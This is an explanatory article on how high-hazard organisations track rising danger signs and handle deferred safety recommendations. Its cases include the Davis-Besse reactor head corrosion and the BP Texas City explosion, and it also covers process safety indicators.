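# How high-hazard organisations track slowly rising danger signs and handle safety recommendations that managers refuse

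## How organisations that can cause major accidents manage safety

A high-hazard organisation, such as a nuclear operator, refinery or airline, is one whose failures can kill many people or cause comparable damage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a similar threshold. Its *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) is guidance for the leaders of any business whose processes or substances could seriously endanger several people or the environment, on or off the site. The Institute of Directors' *Business risk management competency for board members of high hazard industries*, a competence standard for British company directors, also covers railways, offshore energy, bulk storage of liquids and gases, and biological research.

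Accidents at high-hazard sites are rare but can be very large. In 2001 a fertiliser factory on the outskirts of Toulouse exploded, killing 31 people, injuring more than 2,500 and seriously damaging about 10,000 homes. In 2005 the Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded and burned, injuring 43 people. The OECD puts the cost of that accident above €1.25 billion. The managers' main difficulty is that such accidents are too rare for them to work out a site's accident rate by counting. Safety management in these industries therefore consists largely of finding something else to measure and deciding who must act on it.

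### What a clean record proves

If a reactor, or a fleet of similar ones, has run for n years without an accident, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of an accident, p, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It assumes that the years are independent and p stays the same, so the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually put the limit where that chance falls to 5%, since any higher p would have produced at least one accident with more than 95% probability. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from their keyhole operations.

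A thousand reactor-years without an accident (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) are consistent with a rate of 3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in about 333. After forty years without an accident at a single plant, which is a whole career for the people who work there, an analyst can rule out only accident rates above roughly 7% a year.

Regulators want far lower accident rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a subsidiary goal that damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Showing from the operating record alone that reactors meet this goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors together had run for 20,163 reactor-years by the end of 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) yearbook, *Nuclear Power Reactors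 in the World* (2025). In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents in an earlier total of 18,500 reactor-years. That is about one per 6,200 reactor-years, though the total combines very different reactor designs.

Some statisticians object to the rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a bound computed from the record alone ignores everything else people know about the risk, and that a deliberately cautious figure can mislead anyone who uses it in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the caution compounds, because multiplying several 95% limits together gives a result more pessimistic than a 95% limit. Both objections seem right, but they shift the argument to what else people know about the risk and how good that knowledge is.

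A current dispute about reactor pipes shows that even a long record without accidents may not be enough to establish safety. American designers must allow for the largest pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaking completely and instantly. Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, want the NRC to drop that requirement because no such break has happened in more than 20,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, a record of that length shows with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5 in 10,000 a year. The guidance they cite sets the threshold for leaving an accident out of the basic design requirements at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the NRC has so far accepted that guidance only for other types of reactor. The record alone therefore doesn't meet the threshold, and the rest of the case depends on metallurgy. The steels are ductile,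 cracks in them grow slowly and leak before they open wide, and some fracture calculations put the rate of sudden breaks near one in a trillion. Those calculations take credit for inspection and leak detection, so they hold only where people inspect the pipes and look for leaks.

The rule of three has another weakness, which matters more for a plant that is wearing out. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from the textbook *Statistics for Business* lists a constant probability among the rule's conditions, and wear breaks that condition. At the Mihama nuclear plant in Japan, the wall of a 22-inch pipe outside the reactor's primary circuit thinned from 10 millimetres to 1.4 over 28 years without adequate inspection. The pipe burst in 2004 and killed five workers. Each year without a failure had been evidence about a thicker pipe than the one in service the following year. Four workers had died in much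 the same way in 1986 at the Surry plant in Virginia, where erosion had thinned the wall of a feedwater pipe from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. Weaver and colleagues note that the thinning was detectable in both cases. From late 2021, inspectors at the French operator EDF found cracks in pipes at several of its reactors before the pipes broke. The repairs required long outages, but nobody was hurt.

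### Layers of safeguards

Designers of hazardous plants assume that any single safeguard will fail some day, and they put others behind it. In the nuclear industry the name for this is defence in depth. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the work of an advisory group of senior experts, sorts the measures into five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

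1. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant running normally.
2. Control systems and regular inspection catch departures from normal running.
3. Dedicated safety systems, such as emergency cooling, contain the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management limits the damage when events go beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services outside the fence protect the public from a large release.

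The levels are meant to protect physical barriers, which in a water-cooled reactor are the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment building. The IAEA still assesses plants against the same five levels in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

A hypothetical example shows the strength and weakness of relying on several independent safeguards. Suppose a cooling pump trips about once in ten years, and a trip causes a major accident only if three independent safeguards all fail. If each fails one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million, and the accident happens about once in ten million years. If each safeguard decays until it fails one time in ten, the accident happens about once in 10,000 years, a thousand times as often. But the plant's output is unchanged, and the chance of an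 accident in the next ten years is still only one in a thousand, so anyone watching only output and accidents would almost certainly see no change.

Real safeguards are often not fully independent, because a fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the means of stopping it. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the emergency diesel generators for Units 1 to 4 stood in basements or on lower floors, and the tsunami disabled them. Some of those for Units 5 and 6 stood higher up or in watertight rooms and kept working.

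In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of how layers of protection fail. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people at the controls, which are usually short-lived. Others come from latent conditions, such as an unworkable procedure, an alarm nobody trusts, a design fault or too few staff. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years, and they are the ones people can find and fix before an accident, but nothing in the plant's daily work prompts anyone to look. To describe this, Reason borrowed a phrase from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability "a dynamic non-event" because staff keep making small corrections and the successful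 result draws no attention.

A plant's output can even be a misleading guide to its risk. Some risk studies that the IAEA group reviewed in 1996 found that shutdown reactors, which produce nothing, contributed about as much to the frequency of core damage as operating reactors, partly because maintenance takes safety systems out of service.

The IAEA group said that having several layers of protection does not justify running a plant without one of them, even though the remaining layers can make a repair seem less urgent. The group also thought that layers made safety easier to measure. When a plant has several independent layers, no single component needs to be extraordinarily reliable, so components fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, for example, even if they never see the accident it helps prevent.

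### Who decides, who advises and who checks

The licensee, the company that holds the permit to run a hazardous plant, is legally responsible for the plant's safety. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the licensee delegates its authority to the plant manager. Under the plant manager, line managers run the shifts, maintenance and budget. They can order a repair or a shutdown, and they also answer for production.

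Engineers inspect equipment, do calculations and propose action. They usually know most about the condition of a particular component, but they usually cannot stop the plant on their own authority. Large operators also have an internal safety unit, independent of the people it watches, that scrutinises practice at the plant and reports to senior management. The IAEA wants this unit to have equal standing with the other main departments. The unit can take a concern past the plant manager to someone more senior, but line managers still make the decision.

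The board of directors sets the terms on which everyone else manages safety. The OECD allows boards and chief executives to delegate safety tasks, but they remain accountable for them. It asks them to personally help judge how proposed budget cuts would affect safety, to avoid bonus schemes that reward production at safety's expense, and not to dismiss expert opinions. In its *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, likewise expects the boards of offshore drilling companies to make sure that an effective safety management system exists.

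An outside regulator sets safety objectives, reviews the licensee's justification for running the plant and sends inspectors. Much of what it reviews is therefore the licensee's own account. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also grades every power reactor once a year. For 2025, it put 90 of 95 in the top category, which gets the baseline amount of inspection (Nuclear News, *Power & Operations*, 2026). The grades may well be deserved, but a board learns little about its own plant from a top grade because nearly every reactor gets one.

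Safety culture means the attitudes and habits, in an organisation and its people, that give safety problems the attention their importance deserves, ahead of production and schedules. The IAEA's advisers introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They admitted that attitudes are intangible and expected every company to reply that it already did all this, so in 1991 they added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. A later IAEA leaflet distinguishes visible behaviour from the shared assumptions underneath. Because an observer has to infer those assumptions, the concept is hard to test and easy to invoke after an accident as an explanation of everything. It is more useful when someone ties it to a particular act, as the OECD does by asking executives how they would first react if an operator had shut down a plant with high running costs.

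### Two ways to lose a warning

A hazard indicator is a measurement or recorded observation that tends to change as the risk of an accident changes. The thickness of the pipe wall at Mihama is an example. Some indicators count harm already done, and others show whether safeguards still work. A safety recommendation is advice from qualified staff or advisers that the responsible manager should take a specific action to address a risk, such as inspecting a pipe, replacing a part or stopping the plant.

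A warning can fail when nobody connects the rising danger signs, because they are in different logs or each looks minor. It can also fail when somebody connects them and makes a recommendation, but the manager refuses it or puts it off. The OECD's review of past accidents found similar failures among leaders who lacked the information to see that things were getting out of control and leaders who failed to take the necessary action.

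Managers who refuse a safety recommendation are sometimes right. Shutdowns cost money, engineers disagree, and many alarming signs turn out to mean nothing. The organisations that the OECD holds up as models have a "chronic sense of unease". They stop work over weak signals and accept many more false alarms than most process companies do, even though those false alarms cost money.

Each of the two failures also makes the other worse, as an invented example shows. At an ammonia plant, a mechanic finds a sticking relief valve, which is meant to release gas before a vessel bursts, and records it in the maintenance log. Operators note in the shift log that a cooling pump has begun to vibrate. The instrument team's own list shows that a pressure alarm has now failed two tests. Nobody reads all three records. An engineer who knows only about the valve recommends a two-day shutdown to test the other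 eleven. The plant manager weighs one sticking valve against a full order book and nine years without a release, and postpones the tests until the autumn overhaul. Given what he has seen, the decision is defensible. But the tests would have found four more sticking valves, and because they were postponed, the log still shows only one. The pump technician hears that the engineer was refused, so when the vibration gets worse he tightens the mounting and writes nothing down. In July a second engineer asks for a shutdown to replace the pump. The manager looks for a pattern, finds one valve and one old note about vibration, and refuses again.

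## Davis-Besse, where leak signs rose while a safety modification was put off

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor. When they withdrew the cutting machine, the tube tipped to one side, although the steel around it should have held it in place. Beside the tube they found a cavity that went through all 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of the steel, down to a stainless steel lining about 0.3 inches thick. Although it was not designed to do so, the lining had been holding back water at roughly 150 times normal air pressure while the reactor was running.

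At Davis-Besse, signs of a leak built up in different logs for more than three years without anyone putting them together. For twelve years, the company had also cancelled or postponed a modification, priced at about $250,000, that would have let engineers see and clean the whole reactor lid. Most of the detail comes from two investigations in 2002. FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) is a root cause analysis by the licensee, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* is by a team from the regulator that examined the company, the industry and the NRC itself.

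### How the acid got through

At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles pass through the reactor's lid, which engineers call the vessel head. The nozzles are tubes about 4 inches wide, and most of them carry the drives for the control rods. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the reaction. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists the acid but can slowly crack. The head is made of a steel that the acid can attack, so it has a stainless steel lining on the inside, but the outside is unlined.

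FENOC's investigators could reconstruct only a likely sequence. A crack probably started in nozzle 3 around 1990 and broke through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996. At first so little water escaped that the hot metal boiled it away at once, leaving dry boric acid, which does steel little harm. As the crack grew longer, more water leaked out than the head's heat could boil off. The steel cooled, and a pool of concentrated acid formed under the crust of old deposits, where oxygen from the air reached it and the acid could corrode the steel quickly. FENOC estimated that the corrosion advanced an average of 2 inches a year over four years, and perhaps 4 inches a year at the end. About 35 pounds of steel had corroded away, and about 900 pounds of boric acid lay on top of the head.

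Tests of leaking nozzles had already produced corrosion of about 4 inches a year, at leak rates too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. The NRC task force pointed out that, at that speed, a leak could use up the head's safety margin within a single two-year run between refuellings. Few people at the plant or the regulator knew about those tests. Dry acid crystals are harmless, and plant staff had believed that any acid on the hot surface of the head would be dry.

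### Signs of a leak, year by year

Davis-Besse's licence allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, but none through the metal that holds the reactor's pressure, such as the head and its nozzles. Operators could keep the reactor running within that limit if they did not know where the water was coming from, but had to shut it down immediately if they knew that a nozzle was leaking, so the rule gave them no reason to look harder for the source.

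Three other hazard indicators rose with the leak rate. Boric acid dust collected on the fins of the large air coolers inside the reactor building, and staff had to wash it off. Air filters clogged in the radiation monitors, which were there partly to detect leaks. At each refuelling, staff could see some of the acid that had built up on the head. The figures in this table come from the two investigations.

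| Period | Unidentified leak, gallons a minute (limit 1) | Cleanings of the air coolers | Changes of monitor filters | Boric acid on the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | Under 0.1 | None | Monthly | 1996: a light dusting, rust-coloured at one nozzle |
| 1998 | Up about tenfold in the last four months | 5, all from November | Monthly, then weekly late in the year | Fist-sized clumps, more of them red or brown |
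| 1999 | Peak of 0.8, then 0.1–0.3 after May | 14 | Every day or two at the worst, with brown deposits from May | No refuelling |
| 2000 | 0.1–0.3 | 5 | Every one to three weeks | Deposits thick enough to block the camera |
| 2001 to March 2002 | 0.1–0.3 | 4, the last in May 2001 | Every three days by April 2001, every other day by November | About 900 pounds in 2002 |

Staff had a harmless explanation for much of this, and at first it was reasonable. In October 1998 engineers altered the piping around some relief valves, so water seeping past the valves went into the building's air. This caused most of the jump in the leak rate. In May 1999 they restored the piping and the leak rate fell, but it stayed at three to five times its old average. By June the coolers needed washing again. The task force also noticed that the relief valves vent steam, which carries much less boron than water does,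 so they could not have produced all of the acid dust. The flanges above the head had a long history of trouble, and staff suspected that they were leaking too. Inspectors checked the flanges during the May 1999 shutdown and found no leaks, but many people at the plant kept blaming them.

The colour of the deposits was a more specific clue. White deposits show that reactor water is escaping, while red or brown ones suggest that it is also corroding steel. The filters turned brown in May 1999, and a laboratory identified the brown material as iron oxide. That November, an outside analyst concluded that the rust had probably come from a very small steam leak. The task force thought this should have changed how the NRC saw the problem.

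The company treated the clogging of the radiation monitors' filters as a maintenance problem, although the filters were clogging because they were catching material from a leak. It put four portable air filters in the building, with no notable effect. It moved the points where the monitors drew their air to places where the filters clogged more slowly, which probably made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. In November 1999 it persuaded the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown within six hours when both sets of monitors were out of service. Between 1998 and 2002 the monitors went out of service hundreds of times.

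### April 2000

The best chance of finding the damage came during the refuelling shutdown of April 2000. Red-brown acid had flowed out of the drainage holes around the bottom of the head, and about 15 gallons had settled on the rim. An engineer recorded heavy new leakage and signs of corrosion, and recommended a detailed inspection. On the inspection video, people talk about "mountains" of boron, and the camera gets stuck in it.

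A crew used crowbars and then pressurised hot water to clean acid off the reactor head. The job took 282 working hours instead of the planned 30, and the workers' total radiation dose was 16 times the estimate. Somebody removed the washing equipment after the first day without asking the engineer in charge. The engineer knew that acid remained near the centre of the head, but he was running out of time because the head was scheduled to go back on the reactor. Outage managers agreed to stop the cleaning, and nobody assessed in writing whether the reactor could run safely with acid on its head.

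The paperwork then made things look better than they were. Whoever answered the internal problem report wrote that the cleaning had removed the deposits and that a later inspection had found no damage. The company's quality auditors relied on that report without looking at the head or watching the videos, and they praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly.

### Who held which piece

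No single person at Davis-Besse was responsible for all of these signs. One engineer monitored the air coolers and requested the next cleaning as soon as one ended. Chemistry staff changed the monitor filters. Radiation protection staff led most of the cleaning of the head. The company classed this work as decontamination, so detailed work instructions seldom applied. Three engineers in turn managed the reactor's cooling system from 1995 to 2002. The coordinator of the boric acid corrosion programme, who described himself as its caretaker, also looked after the emergency injection pumps, several drainage sumps and, for a time, the spent fuel pool.

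The company had also cut the number of people who might have made the connection. Engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation. In 2000 the company disbanded its independent safety engineering group and gave the group's work to the quality department. Managers often assigned a problem to whoever had reported it, so some engineers stopped entering problems in the corrective action programme, the system for reporting, ranking, investigating, fixing and closing them.

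Davis-Besse staff could have connected the signs using published guidance. In a 1995 guide to boric acid corrosion, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, advised watching the performance of the air coolers to find leaks below about 0.1 gallons a minute. It also mentioned high particle readings in the building's air. Davis-Besse had not added this advice to its procedures.

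The plant had already had a smaller case of corrosion in 1998, when leaking boric acid completely dissolved one of the nuts on a large valve and ate away 93% of another. Staff concluded, among other things, that they had failed to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of serious corrosion. One of the plant's engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001. His last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!", although the acid on the head of his own reactor was red at the time.

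FENOC accepted that nobody had considered the signs together, but its investigators doubted that doing so would have led staff to the head in time. They had some reason for doubt, because a clogged filter does not show where a leak is, and the air coolers stopped needing to be cleaned after May 2001, when the leak was presumably getting worse. The task force concluded that staff should have found the damage by spring 2000 at the latest. Its view seems the stronger one for that date, because by then the red acid was on the head itself and its colour matched the rust on the filters. The engineers needed to clean the centre of the head and look at it, without first having to deduce that there was a hole, but the structure around the head made that very difficult.

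### Twelve years of postponement

The head sits inside a steel structure about 18 feet high, and a layer of insulation lies only about 2 inches above its centre. Staff could reach it only by pushing a camera on a pole through small drainage holes at the bottom edge. In 1996 an engineer estimated that this method covered 50 to 60% of the surface. The three nozzles that turned out to be leaking were all in the central area, which was the hardest to inspect by camera.

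The obvious remedy was to cut larger openings in the structure, which engineers at Davis-Besse first requested in March 1990 after finding leaked acid on the head. That September they telephoned Crystal River, a similar plant in Florida, where workers had cut nine 12-inch openings in two ten-hour shifts and removed half a wheelbarrow of boron. Crystal River's staff thought the work had been worthwhile.

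In 1992 Davis-Besse's managers decided to cancel the project, though FENOC's records date the final approval to September 1993. Their recorded reasons were that powerful cameras made the openings unnecessary and that cleaning had gone well without them. A cancellation request from June 1992 cited two successful cleanings. A second request that September cited three, although the plant had not refuelled in between.

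Engineers proposed the openings again in May 1994. By then, nozzles had cracked at a French reactor, and the engineers described inspections of the Davis-Besse head as "difficult and not always adequate". Only one other American plant of the same make still lacked the openings. In March 1995 the plant engineering manager wanted more information before deciding whether the extra assurance was worth $250,000. In early 1997 the company postponed the work from the 1998 refuelling to the one in 2000 because it had received no new information from the rest of the industry.

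The company approved funding for the modification in late 1998 and scheduled it for 2002. According to the minutes of one meeting, someone asked why it could wait that long and was told that the industry had seen no failures, that staff knew the source of the leakage and it was not on the head, that acid on the head was dry, and that the delay added no risk. In September 2000 a review group recommended postponing the modification again, to 2004. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* attributes this to budget concerns and a plan to replace the whole head in 2004. The new head's structure was to have the same kind of openings.

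The task force counted at least 11 deferrals of the 1994 proposal and concluded that cost was the main reason for the delay. A deferral postpones a recommended action, with or without a new date and interim protection. Some of these deferrals look reasonable on their own. Cutting holes in a structure due for replacement can seem wasteful, and in 1993 both the plants' owners and the NRC had concluded that cracked nozzles were not an immediate danger. The owners had calculated that a leak could corrode the head for six years before the head no longer met the design code, and that routine inspections would reveal the acid long before then.

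That argument made it seem acceptable to put off the openings, but it depended on people being able to see the head, so the delay weakened it. The company also did little to make up for the poor access in the meantime. Before 2002 it did not even schedule inspection and cleaning of the head as refuelling work. When the crew left acid on the head in April 2000, the plan was still to cut the openings at the next refuelling, which would have made a full cleaning possible. Five months later the review group recommended postponing the work to 2004, and FENOC's account of the group's reasons does not mention the acid left on the head.

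The regulator, the NRC, says it takes no part in a licensee's process for approving such modifications. Federal rules let a plant make certain changes without the NRC's permission, and the NRC thought this one would probably not have needed approval. Such a rule makes sense for proposed changes, because the regulator can concentrate on the riskier ones. But it also meant that a company could leave a safety improvement undone for a decade without having to explain why to anyone outside it.

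### What the NRC knew

The NRC inspectors based at the plant knew about most of the signs, as did their supervisor in the regional office. He noted the coolers and filters many times in his daily logbook over about three years, and said he normally raised such matters at the region's morning meeting. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 covered the leakage or its effects. According to the last one, nobody had found the source of the rust, and the company planned a thorough search in 2000. The NRC never documented a check on that search, and the company seems to have carried out only its routine inspections.

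The senior inspector at the plant also learned in April 2000 that there was boric acid on the head. He did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He remembered a small amount of white crystals, and he trusted the company's corrosion programme because he had reviewed it favourably after the valve incident. The following year, an NRC team examined how well the plant handled problems. The team chose cases from a list of one-line summaries and did not select the boric acid report, which was summarised only as a leak of boric acid from the drainage holes. The full report described the deposit's red-brown colour, thickness and 15-gallon volume, and included photographs.

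Under scoring rules the NRC introduced in 2000, a leak above 0.5 gallons a minute, half the permitted limit, would have brought extra inspection. The leak at Davis-Besse had reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999 but stayed below 0.5 once the rules took effect. Nearly everyone at the NRC who dealt with the plant regarded it as a good performer, and the regional office gave most of its attention to plants it was more worried about. In 1999 the agency had also closed the office it had set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to study long-term patterns in operating experience.

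### A negotiated shutdown date

In spring 2001 engineers at Oconee, a South Carolina plant of the same make, found cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones, because a nozzle that cracks all the way round can shoot out of the head. In August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait for its next refuelling, due to start around the end of March 2002. By the end of November every other plant of this make had found cracked nozzles, and all but one had found cracks running around them.

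NRC staff began drafting an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. FENOC then supplied more information, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. In return for the extra weeks, the company promised to examine every nozzle and to take interim measures to reduce the risk.

The NRC later defended the decision. Its staff had judged that a nozzle was very unlikely to fail in the time remaining, and the cracks found in March matched their assumptions. This is a fair defence of their estimate for cracked nozzles, but the worst damage came from acid dissolving the head itself, which the staff had not considered. They had also seen no adequate inspection of the head's central area.

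The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was much harsher in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. NRC staff had instead used guidance meant for licence changes, had not always followed it and had kept little record of how they applied it. The GAO also concluded that the staff's risk estimate was too low, yet still above the level the NRC generally accepts.

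### If the lining had burst

The NRC calculated that a failure of the lining would have opened a hole of about 100 square inches. The emergency cooling system was designed for a full break of the largest pipe, which would open about 2,000 square inches. Control rods would still have dropped into the core, because they fall when they lose power. The NRC therefore said the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits. It also called such a failure unacceptable and said it would have ordered an immediate shutdown had it known.

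The comparison of hole sizes is reassuring only if all the other safeguards would have worked. After a large leak, pumps have to draw water from the floor of the reactor building and send it back to the core, and debris might block the intake. The NRC was already reviewing this safeguard at every plant of this general type, though it thought a serious blockage unlikely in this case. In 2004, however, its analysts put the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of operation at about 6 in 1,000, which is about sixty times the yearly rate in the NRC's goal for core damage. They counted the cracked nozzles, the corroded head and separate defects that engineers had since discovered in the emergency cooling equipment.

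### Penalties and reforms

In 2005 the NRC fined FENOC $5.45 million, the largest penalty the agency had imposed up to that time. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in autumn 2001, when the company was seeking permission to keep the reactor running past December. Juries later convicted two former employees of deceiving the regulator and acquitted a contractor. Together, the two payments were more than 130 times the estimated cost of the openings. The reactor also stood idle for two years before restarting in March 2004 with a head from a Michigan plant that was never finished.

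In February 2003 the NRC ordered operators of all reactors of this general type to inspect the bare metal of their vessel heads and test the nozzles, on a schedule based on the head's age and temperature. It also accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The task force had asked the NRC to step up its involvement as a leak grows, without waiting for the leak to reach the legal limit, and to have inspectors assess the safety implications of modifications that a plant keeps deferring. In 2004 the GAO acknowledged that the NRC had made significant changes, but found that it still had no plans to improve how it spots early signs of decline at a plant or decides when to shut one down.

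## Which measures give early warning, and how to tell a trend from noise

At Davis-Besse, some of the best evidence of the leak came from the routine work of changing clogged filters, which nobody had chosen as a measure of safety. When companies do choose measures, the numbers that are easiest to collect often have little to do with major accidents. The more relevant numbers are usually small, so they go up and down by chance.

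### Leading, lagging and precursor measures

A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are working before harm occurs. A common example is the share of safety inspections that are overdue. A precursor is an event that would have become an accident if one or more further safeguards had failed. An example is a tank with a broken high-level alarm that nearly overflows, but an operator happens to notice and shuts the valve in time.

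The tank example shows that these definitions overlap. Many people would call the near miss a leading indicator because it came before any harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), would call it lagging. Its 2006 guide for chemical plants, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), counts near misses as lagging because a safeguard has already failed. Both labels are defensible, since the near miss came after the alarm failed and before any spill. A relief valve that sticks in a workshop test is a lagging indicator for the valve's maintenance and a leading one for the vessel it protects. Similarly, the filters at Davis-Besse clogged after a nozzle had cracked, but almost three years before anyone found the hole in the reactor's lid.

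It therefore helps to name the event that an indicator is supposed to precede. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, thinks it hardly matters whether people call an indicator leading or lagging, provided it measures how well a safeguard works. Keim (2012) quoted him with approval on behalf of the American oil industry in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*. The labels do suggest a trade-off between early notice and strong evidence, though. An overdue inspection can give a manager months of notice, but many overdue inspections would have found nothing wrong. A tank that almost overflowed is much stronger evidence of danger but may leave much less time to act. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that even leading measures do not predict the future.

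### A record injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. When the tower overflowed, relief valves opened and liquid shot out of a stack with no flare to burn it off. The vapour caught fire, most likely from a backfiring pickup truck. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosions killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers, and injured another 180.

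Eight months before the explosion, the refinery's managers showed a visiting BP executive a "best ever" injury rate. Six days before it, the head of the site told supervisors that 2005 had begun at least as well. Meanwhile, leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If these events are independent, that increase is more than six times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. Better reporting can also raise a count, but it is an unlikely explanation here because staff were afraid to report incidents.

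Injury rates are poor predictors of explosions because injuries and explosions mostly have different causes. Falls, cuts and strains make up much of an ordinary injury count, and the handrails and gloves that prevent them do not correct a faulty level gauge. Explosions are also too rare for the rate to reflect the risk before one happens. BP's rate gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury, so the three deaths at Texas City in 2004 raised it no more than three recordable sprains would have.

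The low injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery influenced decisions. BP's executives considered stepping in further but decided not to because injuries were down. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, concentrated on sites with high injury rates and had planned no thorough inspection of the refinery's process safety.

Much better indicators were available in the unit's computer records. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Each was a precursor of the March 2005 accident, but operators did not report them and managers did not look through the records. Eight serious releases had also come from the same stack. Three appear in no BP database, and the company investigated only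 two of the eight as safety incidents.

### Four tiers and matched pairs

In 2007 the CSB asked the main refinery workers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to write a standard for measuring process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010, and it sorts events and measurements into four tiers. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives exact criteria for the top two tiers, and Keim describes the others.

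| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the worst consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off work; an official evacuation of the neighbourhood; fire damage of $100,000 or more; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An injury that needs more than first aid; fire damage of $2,500 or more; 50 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
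| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards | A process that goes past its safe limits; a safety system that has to act; a smaller leak |
| 4 | Upkeep of the safeguards | Inspections, training, emergency drills and agreed repairs completed on time |

The thresholds depend on how dangerous the substance is and where it escapes. For the most poisonous gases, a release of 5 kg outdoors or 0.5 kg indoors is enough for Tier 1. A release of steam or hot water also counts if it hurts someone.

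The high tower levels at Texas City would have belonged in Tier 3, and the refinery's backlog of unfinished safety actions in Tier 4. Companies, however, publish only Tiers 1 and 2, because API's *Recommended Practice 754* reserves the other two for internal use. This is sensible, since refineries differ so much that comparing their counts of safety-system activations reveals little, whereas a 500 kg leak is the same everywhere. But it means neighbours and investors see only the more lagging indicators. The CSB closed its request in 2022, accepting the standard as an adequate alternative to what it had asked for. Its one regret, recorded in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), was that the drafting committee had included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups.

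Under HSG254, a company writes down what success would look like for each important safeguard, then chooses two indicators. The lagging indicator shows whether the safeguard achieved its purpose, and the leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work it depends on. HSE calls this "dual assurance". Its worked example is a site with 160 chemical storage tanks, where ships unload through flexible hoses that can wear out. Success for the inspection programme means no critical equipment fails through wear. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures, and the leading indicator is the percentage of critical equipment that staff have inspected on schedule.

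Each leading indicator also has a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall must be reported to senior management. HSE wants the management team to set it, not the person who does the work. Companies often already collect the figures for other purposes, but HSE wants one person to gather them all, and Davis-Besse had no such person.

One indicator in a pair can look good while the other looks bad. If inspections are on schedule but worn parts keep failing, HSE concludes that the inspections are probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing has failed, it suspects that the company is measuring the wrong activity. The second conclusion is risky when failures are rare, because a clean record may only mean that one hasn't happened yet. The pipe at Mihama held for 28 years without adequate inspection, and until it burst, a manager could have argued that inspecting it made no difference.

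### How close a reactor came to core damage

A simple count gives a minor near miss the same weight as a severe one. The NRC avoids this with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. For each serious event at an American reactor, analysts use a computer model of that plant to estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. They call this estimate the conditional core damage probability.

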